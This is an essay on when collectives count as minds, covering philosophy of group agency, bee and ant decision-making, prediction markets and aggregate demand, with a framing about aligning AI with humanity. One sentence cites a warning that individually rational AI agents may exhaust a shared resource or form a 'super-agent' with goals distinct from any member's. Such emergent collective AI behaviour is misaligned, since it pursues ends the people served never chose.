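# When a collective counts as a mind, and what this means for aligning AI with humanity

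## What does it mean to call a collective a mind?

A collective is any set of interacting members considered as a whole, such as an insect colony, a crowd, a firm, a state or a species. People routinely describe collectives in mental terms. Newspapers report that the market fears inflation, or that a company wants to move into a new country. Philosophers have argued for decades about how literally to take such sentences, and biologists, economists and, more recently, AI safety researchers have faced the same question.

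Four collectives show how varied the cases are. A honeybee swarm that has left its old hive hangs from a branch while scouts inspect possible nest sites. Scouts that find a good cavity advertise it by dancing, and eventually the whole swarm flies to one site. In a wheat market, thousands of buyers and sellers each trade on what they know, and their trades set a price that none of them chose. A company's board votes to close a factory, and its managers carry out the decision. Humanity has warmed the planet and eradicated smallpox, though no institution makes decisions for all eight billion people.

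The word "mind" runs together at least five claims about a collective:

1. It processes information: what the whole does depends systematically on facts scattered among its members.
2. It is an agent: one can predict its behaviour well by ascribing to it goals and a picture of its surroundings.
3. It has beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from those of its members.
4. It is phenomenally conscious: it has experience, so that there is something it is like to be it.
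5. It has moral standing: its interests count for its own sake, over and above the interests of its members.

A collective can satisfy any of these without satisfying the next. When frost ruins a harvest, the price of wheat rises, and bakers a continent away use less flour without hearing of the frost. The market has processed information, but it didn't need a goal to do so.

When a company's single owner makes every decision, competitors may predict the company very well by treating it as an agent that wants profit and expects demand to fall, but those wants and expectations are simply the owner's. A group with several members and a voting rule can have attitudes that differ from its members' own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes politicians who vote for a ban under pressure from their constituents, though none of them personally favours it.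 An observer would ascribe support for the ban to the group because of the vote.

Having beliefs and goals of this kind doesn't settle whether a collective is conscious. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates awareness from experience. The FBI can be aware of a piece of evidence in the sense that it holds the information, can report it and can act on it. Whether the FBI has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the FBI, is a separate question. List tentatively answers no, but *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle be conscious.

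The distinction between consciousness and moral standing is the most open to dispute. Suppose a swarm had a faint experience of warmth, with nothing pleasant or unpleasant in it and no preference about what came next. The swarm would be conscious, but it is hard to see what anyone could do that would be bad for it. Legal rights do not establish moral standing either. A company can own property and sue because lawmakers found the arrangement useful, and *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) accordingly treats legal and moral agency as separate dimensions.

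### The intentional stance

The idea that successful prediction is what makes something an agent comes largely from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) compares three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can take the physical stance and reason from the system's material make-up and the laws of physics. One can also take the design stance, which means ignoring the materials and assuming that the system will do what its makers intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip.

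The intentional stance is for cases where neither of these is practical. We treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. We then predict that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. People constantly predict one another this way. It also works on machines. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so loses a rook.

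An obvious objection is that the method fits everything, even a lectern, which could count as a rational agent that wants to stay exactly where it is. Dennett answers that the stance adds no predictive power in that case, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its "desires" to match. With people, animals and complicated machines, the stance yields predictions that no other practical method gives.

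A second worry is that agency then depends on the observer. Anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Dennett imagines Martian physicists who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

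The same reasoning applies to collectives. If a shop chain reliably matches its rival's price cuts, a forecaster can predict its response without knowing which manager will notice the cut or which committee will approve the response, and the forecast holds even if all the staff are replaced. *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and the language model Claude, says that an ant colony or a corporation may be easier to predict as something with goals, whereas a random crowd is probably easier to predict from its individual members and the physics of crowding. When treating both the collective and its members as having goals helps prediction, the dialogue calls the collective a superagent composed of subagents.

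The intentional stance works better on some things than on others, and Dennett grants that it works a little even on thermostats and lightning. Asking how much we gain by treating a collective as an agent will therefore often be more useful than asking whether it is one.

### Supervenience

A collective believes and wants what it does because of facts about its parts. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. A group's properties supervene on its members when the group cannot change without a change in the members or in the relations between them, just as a digital photograph cannot change unless some pixel does. The dependence runs only one way, because the members can differ while the group's decision stays the same. For example, a board can approve the same closure by five votes to four or by nine to none.

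Christian List and Philip Pettit, who developed the best-known theory of organised group agents, hold that a group's attitudes and actions supervene on, or are fixed by, what its members contribute. *Hybrid collective intentionality* (Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello, 2020) argues that this view is too narrow. It borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Epstein, in which a Massachusetts transport board can set subway fares only after a parliamentarian, who does not sit on the board, has gavelled it into session. Even if all the members agree on a rise, the board has not decided on one unless the gavel fell, and the members may not know whether it did.

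List and Pettit have a reply for some cases of this type. When shareholders' votes count in proportion to their holdings, they argue, the weighting will show up in how the members are disposed to count votes, and so in facts about the members. This reply is harder to apply to the gavel, and it does not fit another case that Brouwer and colleagues describe, in which a company's outside law firm takes a legal position that nobody inside the company understands.

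These examples do seem to defeat the narrow thesis, but it is easy to repair. If we add the relevant outsiders, documents and equipment to the base, it is still true that nothing about the group can differ unless something in the base differs too. Even then, supervenience leaves open which facts about which people make it true that the company wants to close the factory, and whether any simple rule connects facts about the base to facts about the group.

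### Three views of collective agency

Philosophers who agree about supervenience can still disagree about agency. One view, which we can call the predictive view, is that a collective is an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behavior well. Dennett claims that having beliefs is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. *Interpreting Organizations* applies this kind of account to groups and concludes that some are genuine agents. Defenders of the predictive view do not consider this a lesser kind of agency, because they think humans are agents by the same standard.

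List (2021) objects in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that predictive success is only evidence of agency. On his organisational view, an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. A collective can meet these conditions only if it has the right internal organisation. The philosopher Peter French located a company's organisation in its "internal decision structure", which Fourie describes as a chart of roles and a set of rules that turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision.

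Pedestrians on a street therefore do not form an agent. List thinks the same of workers who go on strike together, because the agency remains with each worker. An organisation can still be an agent when its members disagree bitterly. List's main argument for group agents is that social science cannot do without them. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If the best available theories require such agents, he argues, we have provisional reason to believe they exist.

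In practice these two positions are closer than they sound. List defends group agents on the grounds that they are useful in explanation, which is very close to Dennett's criterion. Dennett argues that rich predictive success places strict requirements on a system's internal organisation. A simple thermostat could equally well regulate a water tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are only minimally about heat. As it gains several ways to sense cold, a choice of fuels and suppliers, and some knowledge of geography, fewer other interpretations fit. The two views will usually give the same answer for a large company. They are more likely to differ on a market, where a defender of the organisational view will ask what in the market represents the goal, even if the prediction is correct.

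The shorthand view denies that a group is an agent in addition to its members. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes one version to Anthony Quinton, in which saying that a group believes something is a short way of saying that most of its members do. Manuel Velasquez, whose objections Fourie reports, argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He holds that only persons literally have beliefs and intentions, because only they have conscious minds to hold them, and that collections of people have only "as if" beliefs and intentions.

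Margaret Gilbert's example of two committees poses a problem for Quinton's version. One committee sets a company's dress code, the other assesses its telephones, and by coincidence they have exactly the same members. All the members think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that the others think so. One can say that the dress code committee disapproves of spandex, while the telephone committee has no view on it. Counting the members' opinions cannot distinguish the committees, because the opinions are identical. The politicians who voted for a ban that none of them favoured pose the opposite problem, because the group has an attitude that its members do not share.

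I think these cases refute the headcount view. They are much weaker against an individualist who counts votes, roles and procedures as facts about individuals, because the committees differ in what their members have undertaken to do. List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* argues that group agents can't be reduced even to this broader set of facts, but *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) contends that the argument is invalid. Velasquez's objection has a different weakness, since it assumes that real belief requires consciousness, which the other two camps deny.

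### Results and goals

On any of these views, a collective can bring about an outcome it does not aim at. Suppose ten crews fish the same bay, each with one boat and each earning 100 a week. A second boat would earn its owner an extra 30 a week, but it would also reduce the fish stock, costing every crew, including the owner's, 5. The owner would gain 25 overall, while the ten crews together would lose 20.

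| Crews with a second boat | Income of a crew with two boats | Income of a crew with one boat | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 125 | 95 | 980 |
| 9 | 85 | 55 | 820 |
| 10 | 80 | – | 800 |

A second boat earns its owner an extra 25 whatever the other crews do. A crew that keeps one boat while the nine others add a second earns 55 instead of 80. So all ten add a second boat, and each earns 80 instead of the 100 it used to earn, which none of them wanted.

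To call the poorer bay a goal of the fleet, we would need evidence that the group would act to restore that outcome if pushed away from it, and would find another route if the usual one were closed. Dennett makes a related point when he says that the patterns of belief and desire in human affairs absorb disturbances that would make a purely physical forecast wrong.

We can apply this test to the crews. If a new buyer pays each of them an extra 20 a week, incomes return to 100. The crews keep the money and nothing brings incomes back down to 80, so the low incomes were a result rather than a goal.

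The number of boats is a harder case. If a storm sinks four of the twenty, their owners will replace them, because each still gains 25 by doing so, and the fleet returns to its old size. That return isn't enough to show correction, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom. A better test is to block the usual route. Suppose the harbour authority charges 30 a week for a second boat. Owners now lose 5 on each, so they sell, and every crew is back to 100 with one boat and no charge. Each crew might like an exemption for itself, but none has reason to want the charge abolished for everyone, and nobody looks for another way to get back to twenty.

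Now suppose that the same crews form a cooperative with a limit of ten boats. When an eleventh appears, the cooperative fines the owner. If he pays the fine and keeps fishing, it bars him from the harbour, and if outsiders start to poach, it hires a patrol. The cooperative responds differently to each disturbance, but every response pushes the number of boats back to ten. This is good evidence that ten boats is the cooperative's goal, even if three crews voted against it. Only the relations between the crews have changed from before. Making this rough test exact is a separate technical problem.

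Humanity has warmed the planet much as the crews thinned out the bay. The eradication of smallpox looks more like the work of the cooperative, because health workers responded to new outbreaks with more vaccination. But particular organisations and governments made these corrections, so the case is weak evidence that humanity itself had a goal.

Alignment means making an AI system act according to the intentions or interests of those it should serve. If it should serve humanity, its developers need to know whether humanity has goals of its own, or whether only its members have goals and together produce results none of them wanted, as in the example of the twenty boats. AI systems can form collectives too. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that individually rational AI agents may exhaust a shared resource, and that simple systems may inadvertently form a "super-agent"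 with goals distinct from those of any member.

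## How does an insect colony decide, and how like a brain is it?

Insect colonies are good for testing claims about collective minds because researchers can mark the members, watch them exchange signals, and give the same choice to a whole colony and to a lone ant. The best-understood case is the honeybee swarm looking for a home.

In late spring or early summer, the queen of a large colony leaves with about two-thirds of the workers. They settle in a cluster near the old hive, and a small part of the swarm starts searching. List and colleagues (2009) call these scouts a search committee of several hundred bees. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, then flies back and directs other scouts to it with a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. Those scouts inspect the site themselves and may dance for it too.

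Scouts dance more for better sites. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) cites observations in which 33 of 41 scouts danced after visiting a good site, but only 18 of 37 after visiting a poor one. Those that danced for the good site also danced more strongly. After a while, scouts stop dancing for a site, and soon after that they stop visiting it, so support for the site declines unless new recruits replace them. The swarm chooses a site when the number of scouts committed to it reaches a quorum. The scouts then make a piping sound, the other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off.

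### Stop signals

Scouts also interfere with one another's dances, as Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) showed in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*. To give a stop signal, a scout butts her head against a dancer and gives off a vibration lasting about a fifth of a second. One signal rarely ends a dance, but several together are likely to. Of the 40 dancers the researchers filmed at close range, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they quit dancing on average 36 seconds after the signals began.

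To find out which scouts were stopping which dancers, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nesting cavities and offered each swarm two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. Before the swarm had chosen, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and only 24 from scouts of their own. Once it had chosen, this difference disappeared (185 against 210). Stop signals at that stage shut down all recruitment, which helps ensure that the scouts are with the swarm when it leaves.

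In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 percent of dancers received stop signals before the decision, compared with 66 percent when there were two boxes. This fits the idea that scouts use the signal mainly against rivals. The evidence that the signals cause dances to end is observational but fairly good. In 109 recorded dances, the signals clustered near the end. This was true even of long dances, which would have had many signals by the middle if the signals had built up steadily over time.

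### One model for neurons and scouts

Neuroscientists describe simple choices by primates in a similar way. In a common experiment, the subject watches a cloud of dots, most of them moving at random, and judges whether the rest are drifting left or right. In the leaky competing accumulator, a model by the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland, one population of neurons gathers evidence for "left" and another for "right". Each population loses some of its activity over time and suppresses the other. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues, 2009) applies the mathematics of such models to both neurons and scouts.

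For two options the model has two equations, which *Prepaid parameter estimation without likelihoods* gives in essentially this form:

dx₁ = (I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂) dt + c dW₁

dx₂ = (I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁) dt + c dW₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the evidence gathered so far for each option, and dx₁ and dx₂ are the changes over a short time dt. I₁ and I₂ are the average strengths of the incoming evidence, k is the leakage rate, w is the strength of the inhibition, and the last term adds random noise of size c. The first x to reach a threshold determines the choice. A higher threshold makes decisions slower but more accurate.

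Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the behaviour of the lead, y = x₁ − x₂:

dy = [(I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)y] dt + noise

If leakage is stronger than inhibition, an existing lead fades, and early evidence is partly lost. If inhibition is stronger, a lead grows on its own, and early evidence counts for too much. When the two are equal, the lead is the accumulated difference in evidence. If both are also large, the total x₁ + x₂ soon settles, so only the lead matters. The model then comes close to the statistically optimal procedure, which has the shortest average decision time for a given error rate.

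We can apply this to a swarm by reading x₁ as the share of scouts committed to the first site. The match then requires several features of the colony:

- a separate population of scouts for each site;
- reports that are noisy but on average favour better sites;
- scouts that drop out over time;
- inhibition that grows with the size of the rival population;
- a quorum.

Optimality also requires the rates to be in the right balance. In the model that Marshall and colleagues proposed for optimal decisions, scouts induced one another to switch directly from one site to the other.

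That mechanism turned out to have a problem, which Seeley and colleagues, with Marshall among them, later pointed out. If scouts also drop out at even a tiny rate, direct switching between two equally good sites ends in a permanent deadlock with half the committed scouts on each side. A model with stop signals can avoid this. Reina, Bose and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, give a version that for two sites reads:

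dx₁/dt = γ₁u − α₁x₁ + ρ₁ux₁ − β₂₁x₂x₁

The share of uncommitted scouts is u. The four terms describe scouts discovering site 1 on their own, scouts abandoning it, dancers recruiting scouts to it, and stop signals from site 2's supporters making site 1's supporters uncommitted again. The equation for site 2 has the same form.

To see how stop signals break a deadlock, suppose the two sites are equally good, with invented rates of 0.2 each for discovery and abandonment and 1 for recruitment. Without stop signals, the colony settles with about 43 percent of the scouts committed to each site and 14 percent uncommitted. Each committed scout then recruits at a rate of 0.14 (the recruitment rate times the uncommitted share) but quits at a rate of 0.2, so if one site gains a small lead by chance, the lead shrinks.

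With the stop-signal rate set to 1, the balance point moves to one-third in each camp and one-third uncommitted. The camps stop equal numbers of each other's scouts, so the signals do not directly favour either side. But each committed scout now recruits at a rate of 0.33 and still quits at 0.2, so a chance lead grows until one site wins. If scouts stopped dancers for their own site as often as they stopped rivals, the larger camp would lose more scouts than the smaller one, and the deadlock would return. So it matters that 213 of the 237 signals on the island went to the rival camp.

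The scouts' equation resembles the neural one, but the simple accumulator has no counterpart to recruitment, and inhibition in the swarm depends on the product of the sizes of the two scout populations, because scouts have to meet to inhibit each other. Theorists have shown that the bee model approximates a leaky competing accumulator when its rates depend on site quality in a suitable way.

Reina and colleagues used the bee model to test whether a colony would follow the laws of psychophysics, the study of how perception varies with the strength of a stimulus. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference a subject can detect is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. If the smallest difference a person can detect from 100 grams is 5 grams, the smallest they can detect from 1,000 grams should be 50. The simulated swarms followed this law when comparing nest quality, and larger swarms detected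 finer differences. Swarms also took longer to decide when there were more sites and less time when the sites were better, much as human subjects do in comparable tasks.

These results come from a model, and Reina and colleagues present them as predictions to test on real colonies. The one earlier attempt they know of, with house-hunting rock ants, did not find Weber's law. They suggest that precision may matter less to rock ants, whose colonies often split between similar nests and reunite later. That explanation may be right, but until someone finds the law in real bees, the model's results are weak evidence that swarms are like brains.

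### Ants alone and in colonies

Researchers can test this more directly with small ants of the genus *Temnothorax*, because a single worker isolated from her colony will choose a nest. These ants prefer dark cavities with narrow entrances. In a colony, a scout that accepts a nest leads nestmates there one at a time, and when enough ants have gathered, they carry the rest of the colony there.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested whether a decoy would change ants' preferences between nests. Suppose nest A is darker and nest B has a narrower entrance. A decoy for A might be just as dark as A but have an even wider entrance, making it clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B. Seeing the decoy tends to make A look better. A chooser that assigned a fixed value to each nest would rank A and B the same way with or without the decoy.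 Decoys changed the preferences of single ants but not those of whole colonies.

A likely explanation is that a scout in a colony usually assesses only one or a few nests, and a scout that has never seen the decoy cannot be influenced by its contrast with A. The same division of labour helps when there are many options. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) recounts an experiment in which single ants usually picked the better of two nests but chose more randomly when they faced four good and four poor ones. Colonies did equally well in both cases.

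The 2018 study measured how long single ants and colonies took to choose when offered either one nest or a good nest and a poor one. Single ants took longer with two nests, which suggests that they were comparing them. Colonies decided faster with two. One would expect this from a race in which the first option to reach a threshold wins, because the earlier of two finishing times is on average shorter than either alone. The faster colony decisions were not obviously less accurate, since single ants chose the poor nest in about 16 percent of cases and colonies in about 18 percent.

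Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that single ants did better than colonies when the task was easy. Recruitment can also make a colony's choices inconsistent. In the model from *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011), the best strength of recruitment depends on the number of options, so adding an option can change a group's preferences. The decoy result therefore shows only that a colony can avoid one error its members tend to make, and a different experiment might show a colony making an error its members avoid.

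Some properties of a colony depend on its size. Gal and Kronauer (2022) found that an ant colony's threshold for responding to heat varies with the number of ants. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* reports that colony size also affects how honeybees respond to stop signals. An insect's reactions in one group may therefore not predict its reactions in a larger one.

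*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through a tight series of spaces. Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 2.5 millimetres long, worked on small versions of the puzzle alone or in groups. People worked on larger versions, with up to 26 of them carrying the largest load. Some human groups could communicate freely, while others were restricted to communication more like that of ants.

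According to the Weizmann Institute's summary, *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, groups of ants did much better than single ants. People whose communication was restricted did worse in groups than alone, and the slowest of these groups did worse than the best groups of ants. Groups of people who could talk did about as well as their average member. The researchers attribute this to people giving up their own considered ideas for consensus, so the group tried the most obvious route first.

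Groups of ants showed what the researchers call emergent short-term memory. A group kept moving in the same direction, which helped it avoid repeating mistakes, and single ants did not show this ability. But a single person still found the puzzle easier than a large group of ants did, the project's leader, Ofer Feinerman, told Nautilus in *The Collective Power of Ants*. The experiment is good evidence that a group can have a memory its members lack, and it also shows that grouping doesn't reliably add intelligence.

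### How far does the comparison with brains go?

A single member of a colony can do much of the colony's work alone. Unlike a neuron, an isolated ant can inspect two nests, remember them and usually pick the better one. If scouts also did this inside a colony, the colony's choice might be little more than a tally of decisions that individual ants had already made.

A colony does not need its ants to compare nests. Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011), in *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, modelled ants with no memory of earlier nests. Each simulated ant accepted a nest if it seemed to meet her own standard and otherwise kept searching. With the values the researchers chose, an ant accepted a good nest on 76 percent of visits and a poor one on 24 percent. The model reproduced the pattern in real colonies with a poor nest 30 centimetres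 away and a good one at 120 centimetres. Most ants that found the good nest first stayed with it, while those that found the poor one first often moved on.

A quorum makes such judgements more reliable. If three ants judge independently and at least two must accept, the chance of accepting the good nest rises from 76 to about 85 percent, and the chance of accepting the poor one falls from 24 to about 15. A single decision-maker with the same information could not improve both figures by becoming stricter or more lenient. Bose and colleagues (2017) describe work by Max Wolf and others showing that quorums have this advantage more generally.

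The colony may be doing something clever even though each ant follows a simple threshold rule. Neurons are much simpler than insects, according to the University of Bristol's statement on the 2009 model, and yet brains make decisions. If each ant only applies a standard, no ant compares the nests, so the comparison happens in the colony as a whole.

Yamamoto and Hasegawa tested this idea with six colonies of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, each with 56 marked workers. They first offered every worker two sugar solutions separately, on three occasions, and 307 of the 336 workers responded consistently. Of these, 104 drank both solutions, 84 drank neither, and 119 drank the 4.0 percent solution but refused the 3.5 percent one. When each colony could then choose between the two solutions, all six favoured the stronger. The workers that accepted only the stronger solution produced this preference,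 since the others treated the two alike. Simple yes-or-no responses can therefore add up to a graded comparison, as Yamamoto and Hasegawa think they do among neurons.

This reply answers the objection that the parts are too simple, but it does not show that the whole is much like a brain. Decision mechanisms vary even among insects. *Temnothorax* colonies decided faster when given a second option, whereas strong inhibition between rival camps would tend to slow them. Sasaki and colleagues found no sign of such inhibition in the colonies' timings, though they do not rule it out. The mathematician Mary Myerscough argues in *Decision-making by ants, bees and brains* that rock ants and honeybees decide in fundamentally different ways.

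The fact that the same equation describes a swarm and a brain is also weak evidence that the swarm has a mind. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* reviews analyses in which three different ways of wiring accumulators together reduce, with suitable settings, to approximately the same one-dimensional model, so a good fit to that model would not show which mechanism was at work. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* uses leaky accumulators to describe the choices of a single bee. An engineer could also build a device from two leaking capacitors that drain each other, with a bell that rings when either reaches a set voltage. It would fit the equations about as well as a swarm does, but few people would say it has a mind.

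Brains also do far more than choose between two options. The same human brain can judge moving dots, remember the result and use it the next day to plan something else. A swarm's nest choice is a single decision that ends when the swarm moves in. Colonies do other things, such as foraging, but these experiments do not show that they combine what they learn from different tasks in anything like the way a brain does.

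### Which senses of "mind" does this reach?

Colonies clearly process information. Their choice of nest depends systematically on facts that no single insect needs to know, and the bee experiments show in detail how those facts spread.

There is also good evidence that a colony is an agent when it chooses a nest. We can often predict where it will go by assuming that it wants a good home and has some picture of what is available, even if the better nest is farther away. Rock ants also pass the harder test of reaching the same outcome by another route, since a colony that splits between two nests can later reunite in the better one. Arguably, the colony meets the organisational view's conditions too, because the number of scouts committed to each site serves as its picture of the world and the scouts' shared standards serve as its goal.

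The case that an insect colony has beliefs and goals of its own is mixed. A swarm can rank two nest sites even though most of its scouts have seen only one, and an ant colony can keep a stable preference where its members would waver. These are attitudes of the colony that its members need not share. The colony's goals are harder to separate from those of its members, because both the scouts and the colony favour good nests. Natural selection has made the members cooperate, so these experiments offer few cases in which the colony pursues something that its members do not.

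None of the experiments directly shows whether a colony has experience or moral standing. They measure which option a colony chooses, how long it takes to choose, and which signals its members exchange. We would need a theory of consciousness to tell whether any of these is a sign of experience.

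## Does a market believe or want anything?

Ants in a colony mostly work towards the same ends, but traders in a market do not, since buyers hope for low prices and sellers for high ones. Journalists nevertheless write that the market expects a rate cut, or wants reassurance from the central bank. Claims about what a market expects are much easier to defend than claims about what it wants.

### Prices and scattered knowledge

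In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody has, or could have, all the knowledge an economy depends on. For example, a shipper knows which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which properties are vacant this week. Planners who work from statistics lose such details because statistics group unlike things together.

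Hayek thought that prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it, as the bakers did when they used less flour without hearing of the frost. In his own example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for tin. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin and makers of substitutes expand. Hayek called the price system a kind of telecommunications, and said it reaches the solution that a single mind with all the information might have reached. He granted that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that they work less well when prices are rigid.

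Prices let manufacturers respond to a tin shortage without knowing its cause, but this limits what we can say the market believes. The price could rise by the same amount because a mine had closed or a new factory had opened, so the rise alone is evidence only that tin is scarcer. Prediction markets avoid this ambiguity by tying each contract to a stated event. A contract pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so we can read a price of 0.60 as a probability of 60 percent.

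### How a market can learn when its traders do not

A trader who follows the well-studied Kelly rule bets the share of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. If she thinks the event has probability p and the contract costs m, where m is less than p, that share is (p − m)/(1 − m). In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that if all traders bet this way and ignore their own effect on the price, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

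Suppose an optimist with 60 thinks the event has a probability of 0.8, while a sceptic with 40 puts it at 0.3. The price is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60. At this price each of them stakes half their money. The optimist spends 30 on 50 contracts that pay 1 each if the event happens, and the sceptic spends 20 on 50 contracts that pay 1 each if it does not. If the event happens, the optimist has the 30 she kept plus 50 from her contracts, and the sceptic has the 20 he kept.

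| | Optimist's wealth | Sceptic's wealth | Price of the next bet of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bet | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| If the event happens | 80 | 20 | 0.70 |
| If it does not | 30 | 70 | 0.45 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the same result. If we treat each trader's starting share of the wealth as the probability that the trader is right, the optimist's probability after the event is 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.60 = 0.8, which matches her 80 of the 100. The market's forecast for the next bet has risen from 0.60 to 0.70, although neither trader has changed their mind. Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs, and the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely.

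They also gave a guarantee that holds for any sequence of events. Suppose a forecaster loses ln(1/q) points on each bet, where q is the probability they gave to what happened. Over any number of bets, the market's total loss exceeds that of any trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the wealth. For the optimist, this is about 0.5 points. So the market forecasts nearly as well as the best trader, even if nobody knows in advance who that is.

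We have good reason to call this forecast the market's own belief. Neither trader believes 0.60, and the price responds to evidence that both of them ignore. But it also responds to things that are not evidence. If someone gave the optimist 100 before the first bet, the price would go to 0.70, just as if the event had already happened once. The Bayesian reading therefore works best when traders' money comes from earlier bets, and most people's money does not. Real gamblers also often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of it, the price kept fluctuating and mainly followed recent outcomes.

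### Traders with no intelligence

The Kelly bettors follow a sophisticated rule. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, used much simpler traders, programs that made random bids and offers. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a course he taught at Carnegie Mellon, where students who had written trading programs asked him to enter one of his own. He and Gode wrote a strategy in one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between her cost and $200, and a buyer offered a random price between zero and what the good was worth to him.

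Economists judge such a market by its efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. When a buyer who values a good at 100 buys it from a seller whose cost is 30, the gain is 70, whatever price they agree on. A market of twelve copies of the one-line program had an efficiency of about 99 percent, much the same as that of a market of human traders. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this but found none.

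An auction's rules can secure most of the possible gain from trade even when buyers bid at random. Suppose a seller with no costs sells one item to the higher of two bidders. The item is worth 100 to one buyer and 40 to the other, and each bids a random amount up to that value. The second buyer wins only 20 percent of the time, so the sale achieves 88 percent of the possible gain on average. Choosing the buyer by coin toss would achieve 70 percent. Sunder reports that with random traders, expected efficiency can be as low as 50 percent if the auction ends after one round, and that further rounds raise this lower bound to 81 percent.

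Gode and Sunder described the ban on trading at a loss as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no real market could impose it. The organisers can check that a buyer has the money to pay, but they don't know what the good is worth to him and have no reason to stop him overpaying. The constraint is instead rational behaviour by the traders, and without it the random traders did not trade efficiently. The market's rules may also matter in ways that Gode and Sunder overlooked. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates their results but finds that those results depend crucially on a subtle assumption about how the market operates.

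The objection about the budget seems right, and it makes "zero intelligence" a misleading name. Each program had the right information about one trader's costs or values and never made a losing trade, but it had no memory, strategy or knowledge of the others. The experiment still shows that a market can match goods to the people who value them most without anyone trying to do so, much as an ant colony can compare two nests even though each ant only applies a standard.

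It is weaker evidence about belief. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 with the random traders and 1.70 with people. A market can evidently allocate goods well even when its prices swing too widely to be very useful as estimates.

### Total demand

A market with an efficiency of 99 percent may still not want to maximise the gains from trade. A person who wants things can usually rank the alternatives, and what she buys reflects the ranking. Economists test for this with the weak axiom of revealed preference. If she buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded a second, she should not buy the second at another time when she could have afforded the first.

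Two people who each pass this test can fail it as a group. Ann gets 10 points of utility from each of her first six apples, nothing from further apples, and 1 point from each pear. Ben has the same tastes with apples and pears reversed. Each starts with four apples and four pears. These are worth 12 in total, whether apples cost 1 and pears 2 or apples cost 2 and pears 1. Each person trades at the going prices to get as much utility as possible for themselves.

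| | Apple 1, pear 2 | Apple 2, pear 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 apples, 3 pears | 6 apples, 0 pears |
| Ben | 0 apples, 6 pears | 3 apples, 6 pears |
| Together | 6 apples, 9 pears | 9 apples, 6 pears |

At the first prices, Ann and Ben together spend 24 on six apples and nine pears, though nine apples and six pears would have cost 21. At the second prices, they spend 24 on nine apples and six pears, though the other basket would have cost 21. These choices would be inconsistent if a single shopper made them, even though Ann and Ben each choose consistently.

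Their market is also unstable. When apples and pears cost the same, Ann and Ben together want exactly the eight apples and eight pears they have. If pears become slightly more expensive, Ann can buy her apples by selling fewer pears, while Ben still wants six. Together they now want more than eight pears, which pushes the price up further.

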